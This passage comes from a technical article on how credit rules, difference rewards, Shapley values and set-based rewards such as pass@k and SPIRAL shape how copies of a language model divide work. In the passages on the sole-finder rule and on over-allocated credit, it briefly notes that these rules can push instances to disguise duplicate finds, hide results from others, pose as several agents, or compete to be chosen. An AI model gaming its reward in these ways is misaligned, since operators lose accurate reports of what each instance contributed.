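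Any other rule adds terms to the reward for being one of several finders, and those terms vary with p(x) in a way that the coverage derivative does not. Such a rule might still produce the best probabilities for some values, but Collet and Korman show that it cannot do so for every set of values. They suppose that another rule produces the best strategy for a long list of options with slightly different values. Each value in use must then solve the same polynomial equation, which is impossible because the equation has at most k − 1 solutions and the list contains at least 2k values in use.

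The best probabilities have an explicit formula. For the options in use,

p(x) = 1 − α / f(x)^(1/(k−1))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two instances and values of 1 and 0.5, α is 1/3 and the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, as before. With sixteen instances, they are about 51% and 49%. In a large team, somebody will almost certainly pick the better option, so each instance does nearly as much good by guarding against a gap at the other one.

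A credit rule is useful when the instances can judge what the options are worth and the operator cannot. An operator who knows the values can compute these probabilities and have a random number generator choose for each instance, or do better still by assigning the options.

### What no credit rule can recover

As the first section noted, even the best symmetric strategy may secure only about 63% of what assigning each instance its own option would. If k instances each choose at random among k equal options, the chance that all of them miss a given option is (1 − 1/k)^k. This approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows, which leaves about 63% of the options covered on average.

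If 1,000 instances each pick independently among 1,000 options with equal probability, about 368 options get no instance, 368 get exactly one and 264 get two or more. The overlap comes from chance, not from bad choices. A credit rule can change the probabilities with which instances choose, but it cannot make one instance's choice depend on another's.

The ratio of the best assignment to the symmetric result is 1.52 for eight instances and eight options, and it approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Under the sole-finder rule, it never exceeds this limit, because instances could always pick uniformly at random among the k most valuable options. That would cover each one with a probability above 63%, and the best symmetric strategy does at least as well.

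The sole-finder rule also leaves much useful work unrewarded. The 1,000 instances cover 632 options, but the rule rewards only the 368 that a single instance found. So an operator should not treat credit under this rule as a record of what the team found.

### How pooling information can reduce discovery

Instances often share what they have learned before they choose, which improves each one's judgment but can make the team worse at searching. Nakajima shows this with sixteen boxes, one of which holds a jackpot. Each of eight searchers receives a private clue that names the right box with probability 0.20 and otherwise names a wrong box at random. Each searcher opens one box, and the group succeeds if anyone opens the right one.

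If the searchers follow their own clues, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.8322. If they instead pool their clues and all open the box named most often, each searcher's chance of being right nearly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.3835, but the group's chance of success also falls to 0.3835 because it opens only one box.

If the searchers pool their clues, a planner who sends them to the eight most likely boxes succeeds with probability 0.8594. Nakajima also calculates what happens if they pool their clues but choose for themselves under the equal-split rule, all following the same probabilities.

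| Method | Chance that the group finds the jackpot | Different boxes opened, on average | Searchers at the right box, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone opens the most-named box | 0.3835 | 1.00 | 3.07 |
| Pooled clues with equal split | 0.5991 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| Everyone follows a private clue | 0.8322 | 6.16 | 1.60 |
| A planner assigns eight boxes | 0.8594 | 8.00 | 0.86 |

The last column shows that the extra accuracy goes into duplicate finds. When everyone opens the most-named box, about three searchers on average open the right one, but in any single search either all eight do or none does. When they are right, seven of the eight choices add nothing. The planner sends fewer searchers to the right box on average, but never more than one.

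Pooling hurts this much only because the searchers rank sixteen boxes and then all open the top one. Eight searchers who ignore their clues and open eight different boxes succeed half the time. Even eight who each pick a box at random succeed with probability 0.4033, slightly more often than the group that follows the most popular clue.

If even one searcher defers to the group's favorite while the other seven follow their own clues, success falls from 0.8322 to 0.7913. At least one clue already points to the favorite, so deferring adds no new box to the search and may remove one that nobody else would have opened.

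Equal split spreads the searchers out, but they still concentrate on the boxes with the most clues. In a very large version of the problem with the same proportions, they ignore every box with fewer than two clues. Private clue-following then beats equal split by 30 percentage points, and almost 29 of those come from cases in which exactly one clue pointed to the jackpot. The sole-finder rule would restore the planner's 0.8594 in any pure equilibrium, but searchers without labels have no way to settle on the same equilibrium.

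These results hold only when the evidence is weak. If clues are reliable and plentiful enough, the most-named box is almost always right and the difference between the methods disappears. Consensus is most harmful when nobody has a strong lead, as in the early stages of research.

The strong result for private clues also holds only if the clues are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Nakajima therefore adds a common clue that each searcher copies with some probability instead of drawing its own. The table gives the group's chance of success.

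| Probability of copying | Most-named box | Equal split | Private clues | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.599 | 0.832 | 0.859 |
| 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.552 | 0.655 | 0.768 |
| 0.8 | 0.221 | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.664 |
| 0.95 | 0.202 | 0.380 | 0.262 | 0.598 |

Once searchers copy the common clue more than about 79% of the time, equal split beats private judgment. The planner's advantage over private judgment grows from 3 percentage points without copying to 34 at the highest level of copying in the table. Instances that start from one prompt and read the same files are probably more like the searchers in the lower rows than those in the first, so leaving them to their own judgment is a poor substitute for assigning the work.

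Copying can also make a vote misleading. If the copying probability is 0.4 and six searchers name one box while two name another, the box with two votes is about 22% more likely to hold the jackpot, because the six votes may be mostly one clue repeated. An operator who ranks hypotheses by how many copies of a model propose them could likewise favor the less likely one.

### Repeated choices, uncertain values and missed duplicates

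In most of these results, each instance chooses once, at the same time as the others. Real instances work for hours and can change course when they learn something. Bergstrom and colleagues studied a race to solve a large problem in which scientists can publish partial results along the way. Sharing them can slow the solution by deterring important contributors from joining. An operator can order instances to stay on a problem, but a scoring rule that rewards each early step could similarly deter instances from choosing that problem.

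The models also assume that instances know what the options are worth. Copies of one model are likely to misjudge values in the same direction, and spreading out then partly protects the team from the error. In the two-option example, suppose the instances have the values backwards. Under full credit, both take the option that is actually worth 0.5, so the team covers 0.5. Under the sole-finder rule, they still choose the better option a third of the time, and coverage is 1.

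Some guarantees still hold when instances don't know exactly how their abilities differ. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) models players who divide their effort among several projects and know one another's abilities only as probabilities. If each project pays every participant at least its marginal contribution, the expected result is still at least half of the optimum. But if each unit of effort reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount, the share of the optimum that a team achieves can shrink as the team grows. This could matter to an operator who lowers each instance's score according to the computation it uses.

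Unreliable search causes less trouble, because under the sole-finder rule an instance then earns credit only when it succeeds and every other instance on the same option fails. Its average credit therefore equals what it adds to the team's result. The rule still rewards a second search when the first is likely to fail, as long as the operator withholds credit only for duplicate finds, not for duplicate attempts.

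Detecting those duplicate finds is the hardest requirement to meet. Two instances may fix one bug with different patches or state one hypothesis in different words, and an evaluator that misses the match gives both full credit. In the two-option example, coverage is 1.156 if the evaluator catches 80% of duplicates, close to the 1.167 with perfect detection. If it catches only half, coverage falls to 1, no better than under full credit, because the better option then has at least as high an expected reward even when the other instance is certain to choose it. An evaluator that mistakes two different results for duplicates denies both instances credit for useful work. The sole-finder rule also gives an instance a reason to disguise a duplicate or to keep others from finding what it has found.

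## Paying each instance for what the team would lose without it

The sole-finder rule depends on counting how many instances found the same option, which is difficult when findings overlap only in part. Suppose two instances each fix three bugs and two of the bugs are the same. The team has fixed four bugs, and with either instance missing it would have fixed three, so each instance's marginal contribution is one bug. A reward equal to the marginal contribution, known as a difference reward, requires no count of finders. The operator only has to measure the team's result G with and without instance i:

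D_i = G(team) − G(team without i)

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer used this reward at NASA's Ames Research Center to control large groups of simple learning programs. They named it the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

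The second term leaves instance i out, so i cannot change it. If the other instances keep their choices and i switches from option a to option b, the second term cancels:

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = G(b) − G(a)

When an instance is paid what the team would lose without it, a choice that raises its own reward by 2 also raises the team's result by 2. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) extends this to any reward equal to the team's result minus a term that doesn't depend on the instance's own choice. The simplest version subtracts nothing and pays every instance the team's whole result. This shared reward differs from full credit, which pays an instance only for its own find.

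### Three instances and a spare option

Suppose two instances work on option A, worth 6, a third works on option B, worth 3, and no instance works on option C, worth 2. The team's result is 9. The table shows the reward each rule gives, and what one of the instances on A would receive if it alone moved to C.

| Rule | Each instance on A | Instance on B | Sum of rewards | Reward after moving from A to C |
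| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 6 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The move would raise the team's result from 9 to 11, but of these three rules, only marginal contribution would leave the instance better off for making it. The instance's reward would fall from 6 to 2 under full credit and from 3 to 2 under the Shapley value. A shared reward would also make the move worthwhile, because every instance's reward would rise from 9 to 11.

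The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is an instance's marginal contribution averaged over every possible order in which the instances could join the team one at a time. Whichever of the two instances on A joins first adds 6, and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each gets 3. With n instances on an option, each joins first in 1/n of the orders and gets 1/n of the option's value. When the team's result is coverage, the Shapley value therefore gives the same shares as the equal-split rule.

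The difference reward is also the sole-finder rule, because without an instance, the team loses only the value of the options that no other instance found. The results of the previous section therefore apply here, including the upper bound of 2 on the price of anarchy.

Each instance's marginal contribution assumes that all the others stay, so an operator using these figures to decide which instances to shut down has to recalculate after every removal. For example, both instances on A have a contribution of zero, but an operator who shut both down would lose 6.

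### Why the team's whole result is a noisy reward

Even if a shared reward also gives the right incentive, subtracting the result the team would get without the instance is useful because, in a large team, most changes in the shared reward come from what other instances did. An instance that makes a good choice while others make bad ones can get a lower reward.

Wolpert and colleagues measured the effect with 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, week after week. A night with x visitors was worth x · e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors and close to zero in a large crowd. Each agent kept its own running estimate of what every night paid. In a typical run after 2,000 weeks, the results were:

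| Reward | Weekly result for the group |
| --- | --- |
| Equal split of each night's value | 3.25 |
| Shared reward | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

Under equal split, the agents spread evenly over the week, with about 24 on each night, four times the ideal number. Under the difference reward, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 went on the seventh. That night was worthless, but none of the 132 could improve anything by switching, because a seventh agent on any other night would have lowered that night's value. Groups with the shared reward also reached the best result eventually, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as groups with the difference reward.

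The bar problem is an extreme case, with far more agents than useful places. Unlike copies of a model with identical contexts, the agents also had separate estimates, which let them settle into different habits.

### Results that need more than one instance

Instances on the same option are substitutes, since either can replace the other. Instances can also be complements, with each worth more when the other is present. Suppose a result worth 10 requires one instance to prove a lemma and another to derive the theorem from it. If either is missing, the team has nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of 10, and the two add up to twice the value of the result. In the earlier example with substitutes, the contributions added up to too little, only 3 for a result worth 9. Shapley values always add up to the value of the team's result, and here they are 5 and 5.

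The mismatch is harmless if credit is only a training score, but it matters if credit is a share of a fixed computation budget, because the operator cannot hand out 20 units when there are 10. Scaling the rewards so that they always add up to the team's result damages the incentive. Suppose one instance could earn 6 by working alone on something else. With a difference reward of 10 it stays, and the team gets 10. If the operator scales the rewards down to 5 each, the instance does better by leaving, and the team gets 6. The Shapley value fails in the same way. Halving all rewards in every situation would be safe, because the instance would then compare 5 for staying with 3 for leaving. Handing out more in total than the team produces also gives an instance an incentive to pose as several indispensable ones.

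Difference rewards do not help a team start a project that needs both instances at once. Suppose the two instances are working on separate tasks worth 1 each, and the joint project is worth 10. An instance that switched alone would produce nothing and lose its 1, so neither switches, and the team stays at 2. The limit on the price of anarchy does not apply, because it assumes diminishing returns. The instances would have to switch together, which makes this a coordination problem.

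Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that once agents interact, no fixed number per agent can account for what every possible group would achieve. In the lemma example, each instance achieves nothing alone, so each number would have to be 0, but the two numbers would also have to add up to 10. An instance's contribution therefore depends on which others are present, and a score earned in one team may be meaningless in another.

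### Which team results favor specialists

A difference reward encourages instances to divide the work only if doing so improves the team's result. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out when it does. In their model, each agent has one unit of effort to distribute over M tasks. One function turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the scores into the team's result. The paper compares the best result agents can achieve when free to differ with the best they can achieve when they all distribute their effort identically.

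Whether specialists outperform identical agents depends mainly on how the efforts on one task combine. Specialists do better if a task's score rises when the same total effort is split less evenly among the agents. In the extreme case, only the largest single effort on a task counts, as when one instance is enough to find a bug. With four agents, four such tasks and a team result equal to the average task score, specialists that each take a different task achieve 1, while identical agents that each put a quarter of their effort into every task achieve 1/4. With M agents and M tasks, the advantage is (M − 1)/M. If a task's score is the average or the smallest effort on it, agents that can divide their effort freely gain nothing by specializing.

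Whether specialists have an advantage also depends on how the task scores combine into the team's result. They have one if the result is the average or the lowest of the scores, but not if only the best score counts, because everyone can then work on the same task. Coverage therefore favors specialists, since only one instance needs to find each option.

Amir and colleagues trained agents in simple allocation games and in a simulation where they moved toward goals. Specialists had an advantage only where the theory predicted one. The advantage disappeared when agents with identical weights could sense each other, because they then learned to behave differently.

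Their identical agents all do the same thing, whereas copies of a language model can spread out by choosing at random. How much this helps depends on how the tasks combine. Four instances that each pick one of four tasks at random cover 68% of them on average. But if the result is worthless unless every task is done, they succeed only 9% of the time (24 of 256 combinations). Assigning the work is therefore much more valuable when the tasks are parts of one product than when they are independent bugs.

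### Reconstructing a result that never happened

The operator never ran the team without instance i, so has to estimate what that team would have achieved. This is easy when instances search in parallel and never read each other's work, because the operator can delete i's findings and score the rest. For sixteen instances fixing bugs, the operator runs the test suite sixteen more times, leaving out a different instance's patches each time, without any model having to generate anything.

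Deleting an instance's work can understate its contribution when other instances have built on that work. If instance 1 proves a lemma and instance 2 uses it to prove a theorem, deleting only the lemma from the record leaves the theorem in place, so instance 1 seems to have contributed nothing. Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by also removing everything that the agent's behavior affected. This requires knowing what the agent affected, but not how the others would have behaved without it.

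*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses deletion to train one model that acts both as a planner, which splits up a question, and as the workers that answer the parts. The method takes its name from the Shapley value, whose general formula for N agents is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here S runs over every group that excludes agent i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what the group would achieve. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which the members of S, and no other agents, come before i. Sixteen agents can form 65,536 groups, and for 1,000 agents the number of groups has 302 digits. The researchers consider the exact calculation intractable, so they mask one worker's part of the record and measure how the score changes, which is a difference reward by the definitions used here.

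With the open model Qwen3-8B, their system averaged 32.6% on four sets of questions that require searching for and combining information. The best system that gave every agent the same reward averaged 30.8%, and a single trained agent averaged 27.9%. Marginal credit may not explain the whole difference, because the reward also included the team's final score and a bonus for valid use of tools.

#### Running the team again without one member

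In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use teams of two agents, a Thinker that writes out reasoning about a math problem and a Solver that reads it and gives the answer. To find out how the team would do without the Thinker, they also have the Solver answer each problem without seeing the Thinker's text. The Thinker's reward depends on how much better the team did than the Solver alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the team's score with its own solo score.

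They trained four small models on 7,500 problems and compared this method with a shared reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Untrained | Shared reward | Marginal contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

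The gains over the shared reward were 5 to 11 problems out of 500, each from a single training run. Across all the test sets, marginal contribution did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, with large differences in both directions on the smallest sets. It also used more computation, because every team attempt required an extra solo attempt by the Solver, and the researchers did not give the shared-reward teams extra training to compensate. Marginal contribution may have a small advantage, but these results do not establish it.

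The compute needed for reruns grows quickly with the size of the team. Rerunning a team of sixteen once without each member adds 240 instance runs to the original sixteen. A shared task list also changes what a rerun measures. Suppose two instances take tasks worth 6 and 3. If the operator deletes each instance's work from the record in turn, their contributions are 6 and 3. In a rerun, whichever instance remains would take the task worth 6, so each contributes only 3. The rerun better estimates what a second instance is worth to the operator, while deletion shows who did which work.

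#### Replacing one message

An operator can replace an instance's action with something else instead of removing the instance. When Wolpert and Tumer tried this in the bar problem, replacing an agent's choice with an average of all the possible choices led to better results than removing the agent, because it canceled more of the noise from the other agents.

The incentive is the same with either method. Take an instance on A in the earlier example, and let the baseline be the team's average result if that instance picked A, B or C at random. The possible results are 9, 9 and 11, so the baseline is 9.67. Staying on A then earns −0.67 and moving to C earns 1.33. Under removal, staying earns 0 and moving earns 2. Moving raises the score by 2 in both cases, but removal measures whether the instance was worth running, while replacement measures whether its choice was better than its usual one.

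In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply replacement to language models. They return to the point where an agent wrote a message, have the model write several alternatives, and let the rest of the team continue from each one. Comparing the final scores measures the value of the message itself. Deleting the message would also measure the effect of the agent's absence, which is the same whatever the agent might have written.

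Chen and colleagues tested the estimates on a team in which one agent plans and another solves. With four continuations per alternative, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16. Two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so the four-continuation estimate was nearly as good as it could be. A separate model trained to predict the values from the same data reached 0.29. A team trained with the estimates scored 8.3 percentage points higher on MATH500 than a team with a shared reward. Training also used 37% fewer tokens than a method with a learned predictor, since only the messages after the replaced one had to be generated again.

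The method requires a complete record of everything that affects the later agents, including tool results and memory. It offers no guarantee if they depend on something the operator cannot restore, such as a website that has since changed. A fixed number of continuations also gives each message fewer alternatives as the workflow gets longer. Eight continuations divided among five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each, and a comparison needs at least two.

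### Estimating contributions from ordinary training data

Inferring contributions from past runs would take the least compute, but Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the rewards alone are not enough. They imagine two agents that each output 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one system the reward is always agent 1's output, and in another it is always agent 2's. Both systems receive a reward of 1 half the time, so any formula based only on the distribution of rewards must give agent 1 the same credit in both, even though agent 1 completely determines the reward in the first system and has no effect on it in the second.

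The proof still allows estimates from richer data. A record linking each reward to every agent's output would distinguish the two systems immediately, since the reward would always match one agent's output. An operator who wants to assign credit later should therefore keep the outputs the team did not use.

Ben-Gal and Tong show that crediting only the agent whose output the team used creates the wrong incentive. In their example, a router uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer 20%, and a correct answer is worth 1.

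| Who is right | Team's average score | Average pay to agent 1 if only the chosen agent earns credit | Agent 1's marginal contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 earns 0.8 even though the team would do as well without it. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 receives no penalty for crowding out the correct answer. In general, the rule over-rewards an agent by exactly the amount the agent takes from its competitors, so training makes agents better at getting chosen but not necessarily better at helping the team.

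A shared reward does not have this flaw. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on an agent's own output leaves the average training update unchanged. A valid marginal-contribution reward therefore produces the same average update as a shared reward and can help only by reducing noise. This result weakens the common argument, which Li and colleagues also make, that shared rewards teach agents to free-ride. A redundant Thinker receives the reward whatever it writes, so on average the reward teaches it nothing.

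Estimated contributions can be noisier than a shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of three small Llama agents on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a router that learned which answer to use. Exact contributions would have had 37% as much noise as the shared reward. Their first estimate had 1.9 times as much early in training and 15.4 times as much at the end, because it divided by the router's probability of choosing an answer, which became tiny for some agents. A revised estimate without that division had 73% as much noise as the shared reward, but the teams still learned no better than with the shared reward.

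With nine agents, rewarding marginal contribution did help. In this test the router picked an answer at random, and the researchers estimated whether an unused answer was correct by counting how many other answers agreed with it, so they didn't have to generate any more. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights.

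| Learning rate | Shared reward | Credit only for the chosen agent | Marginal contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

Rewarding marginal contribution beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 direct comparisons. At the highest of these rates, four of ten agents with the shared reward were clearly worse after training than before, compared with none of those rewarded for marginal contribution. The advantage over crediting only the chosen agent was not statistically significant, but random selection also removes that rule's bias, since no agent can make itself more likely to be chosen. The nine agents all answered the same questions and never had to choose between tasks, so their faster learning did not come from dividing the work.

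## Training one model so that its attempts differ

Set rewards and novelty bonuses are meant to make a model's attempts more varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to do the opposite.

### Why scoring each attempt alone narrows a model's choices

In a common training procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each question. A checker scores each attempt separately, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

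Suppose a model is learning to solve geometry problems that all look alike to it. Algebra solves 60% of them, and drawing an extra line solves the other 40%. Algebra scores 0.6 on average and drawing a line scores 0.4, however common either method becomes, so training shifts probability toward algebra until nearly every attempt uses it. A thousand attempts together then solve 60% of the problems, the same as one attempt, because they all fail on the same ones. This is the full-credit rule again, and it causes the same crowding.

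Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, looked for this kind of crowding inside single responses. Their model had learned to branch partway through a problem into two separate lines of reasoning, called paths, and then summarize them. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, they collected 1,156 pairs of paths and had GPT-5-mini rate the similarity of each pair. About 62% scored 0.9 or more. For example, when asked how many complex numbers satisfy z⁵ = z̄, the model made an algebra mistake before it branched. Both paths then repeated the mistake using the same method, and the model answered 8 instead of 7.

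Qian and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer causes this similarity, because all paths use the same weights and training strengthens whichever approach is most reliable. They measured the similarity at only one point in training, so their result cannot show how similar the paths were at the start. They do not claim that collapse is inevitable.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GRPO raised a small Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks from 19% to 43%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 63% to 69%. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

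### Scoring attempts as a set

The most common set reward gives 1 if at least one of k attempts is correct and 0 otherwise. If each attempt solves a question with probability p, the expected score, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the coverage formula from the first section for a single option worth 1. In the geometry example, a model that maximizes pass@4 uses algebra 53% of the time and draws a line 47% of the time. Four attempts then solve 94% of the problems instead of 60%, but a single attempt solves only 51%.

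The formula does not measure variety. On any one question, two correct attempts score the same whether they use one method or two, and anything that raises p raises both the ordinary score and the set score. Set rewards spread attempts out only because the model uses the same weights for many questions. An approach that usually fails may be the only one that solves some of them, and those successes count for more under a set reward than under an ordinary one.

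If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, a small increase in p raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 4, progress on a question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts almost four times as much as in ordinary training, while progress on a question that it solves 90% of the time counts for almost nothing.

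*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, with the first proposal to train on pass@k with reinforcement learning, although earlier researchers had studied rewards for the best of several trials. Tang and colleagues reward each attempt with its marginal contribution to the set's score, or leave-one-out credit:

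A_i = max(all k scores) − max(the other k − 1 scores)

Suppose a model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The set scores 1 with the first attempt and 0 without it, so the first attempt receives a credit of 1. Removing any other attempt doesn't change the score, so the other three receive 0. If the first two attempts are both correct, removing either one still leaves a correct answer, so all four receive 0.

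A group of four therefore produces a training signal only when exactly one attempt is correct, which happens with probability 4p(1 − p)³. In ordinary training, the model learns from every group that contains both correct and wrong attempts.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Groups that give a signal, ordinary training | Groups that give a signal, leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
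| 5% | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 0.4% |

On easy questions, learning almost stops. This keeps training from making the favorite approach more dominant, but the model also stops learning to avoid its occasional mistakes. On very hard questions, the model learns little under either method, because when the chance of success is 1%, about 96% of groups contain no correct attempt. A set reward makes better use of a rare success but cannot produce one. Tang and colleagues point out that the signal appears most often when the model solves a question about once in k attempts, so a larger k shifts learning toward harder questions.

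#### Averaging over many smaller sets

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reduces the number of groups without a signal by making more attempts than a set contains. It averages each attempt's leave-one-out credit over every possible set of size k. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and k is 4. Each correct attempt is the only correct one in 20 of the 70 possible sets, so it receives a credit of 20/70, or about 0.29. If all eight attempts formed one set, both would receive nothing. The credit for each correct attempt falls gradually, from 0.5 when only one attempt is correct to zero when six or more are.

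They trained two open models on math and coding problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The table compares training on single attempts with training on sets of eight. It shows the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and test | Single-attempt training: 1 attempt | Single-attempt training: 16 attempts | Set training: 1 attempt | Set training: 16 attempts |
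| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, math | 22.2% | 42.6% | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7% | 61.0% | 35.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 51.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4% | 72.8% | 63.6% | 79.3% |

Set training lowered the score on a single attempt by 2 to 4 percentage points and raised the score on sixteen attempts by 5 to 11 points. An operator who runs many instances on one problem benefits from this only if they can tell which answer is correct, for example with a test suite or a proof checker.

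*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why set training can lower accuracy on single attempts. This training emphasizes questions that the model rarely solves, and because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, an update that helps with those can hurt performance on others. Walder and Karkhanis avoided the loss in one experiment by training on sets of eight for 1,500 steps and then on single attempts. The final model matched one trained only on single attempts when given one attempt, and still outperformed it when given several.

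Set training can also improve single attempts when ordinary training has stalled. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles, Gemma with ordinary training solved only 12% of the training puzzles even once. With sets of eight, it solved 84%, and its single-attempt accuracy on new puzzles was 27%, compared with 2% after ordinary training. When all 16 attempts formed one set, as in Tang and colleagues' method, the model solved only 22% of the training puzzles. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noisier estimates, since there are no smaller sets to average over.

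### SPIRAL: rewarding attempts that combine well

Pass@k counts only the best attempt in a set, but a model can sometimes build a correct answer from several incomplete ones. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, train one model both to make useful sets of attempts and to combine them. For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts.
2. The procedure picks four different sets of four attempts at random from the 70 possible sets.
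3. The model reads the attempts in each set and writes a final answer, four times for each set.
4. A checker scores the 16 final answers. It does not score the original attempts.

A set's score is the share of its four final answers that are correct. Its advantage is that score minus the average score of the four sets, and each attempt receives the average advantage of the sets that contain it. If the sets score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so an attempt that is only in the first two sets receives 0.25 and an attempt that is only in the last receives −0.5. An attempt with a wrong answer can receive positive credit if it contains an idea that helps the model write a correct final answer. Each final answer receives ordinary credit, based on how it compares with the other answers written from the same set.

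Leave-one-out credit works for pass@k because the winning answer is one of the attempts. In SPIRAL, the final answer is a new text, and it may depend on two attempts that are useless separately, like the lemma and the theorem in the previous section. SPIRAL therefore compares whole sets of the same size and never has to estimate what three attempts would have achieved. The resulting credit is imprecise because each attempt appears in only two sets on average, so its credit depends heavily on which other attempts the procedure happens to group it with. About 6% of attempts appear in no set.

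The method comes from set reinforcement learning, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) made it practical for language models by reusing each attempt in several sets, much as Walder and Karkhanis do, instead of generating new attempts for every set.

Hamid and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math problems with SPIRAL and with GRPO. Both methods could use up to 98,304 tokens per question, which SPIRAL divided among 24 texts and GRPO among 12 attempts that could each be twice as long. When each trained model made attempts without combining them, SPIRAL was up to 11 times as efficient as GRPO at turning additional attempts into solved problems. When the models repeatedly combined their attempts, SPIRAL performed up to 15% better.

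The first result is better evidence that the attempts became more varied, because the second partly reflects practice at combining attempts, which the GRPO model never had in training. The models did about as well as each other when they made one longer attempt or took a majority vote, so the benefit depends on how an operator uses the attempts. Both figures are best cases for one small model on one kind of task.

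SPIRAL's results are hard to reconcile with Qian and colleagues' argument, because SPIRAL also rewards only final answers. A likely reason is that Qian and colleagues' model writes both paths in one response, which receives one score, so the score does not show which path helped. SPIRAL tries each attempt in different combinations, and this gives some evidence of which attempts are useful together.

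### Paying directly for difference

A novelty bonus rewards an attempt for being different from other attempts, whether or not it is correct. The idea comes from novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects candidates for behaving in new ways instead of for scoring well, and from quality-diversity methods, which keep the best candidate of each kind.

#### Different actions in copies of one environment

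*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to act in up to four copies of the same text-based environment at once. The environments were ALFWorld, which has household tasks such as finding a pencil and putting it on a desk, and ScienceWorld, which has elementary science experiments. The model succeeds if it reaches the goal in any copy. A single instance controls all the copies and sees what happens in each, so it can plan different actions across them, which separate instances can't do in the same way without communicating.

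The first bonus rewards diverse actions. At each step, if the model acts in m copies of the environment, the bonus is

R_action = (1/m) Σ_i α^(d_i) + ω^w

Here d_i is the number of times the model has repeated the chosen action in copy i, and w is the number of repeated actions across the copies at this step. The factors α and ω are between 0 and 1, so every repetition shrinks the bonus. Suppose both are 0.5. If the model opens a different drawer in each of four copies, it receives 1 + 1 = 2. If it opens the same drawer in all four, that counts as three repetitions, and it receives 1 + 0.5³, or about 1.13.

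The second bonus rewards diverse state transitions, meaning combinations of a situation and the action the model takes in it:

R_transition = (1/m) Σ_i γ^(D_i) + (1/m) Σ_i β^(W_i)

D_i counts how often the combination has recurred in copy i, and W_i counts the other copies in which it has already occurred. The factors γ and β again shrink the bonus with each repetition. Opening a door a second time counts as new if the situation has changed, for example because the model has since picked up an object.

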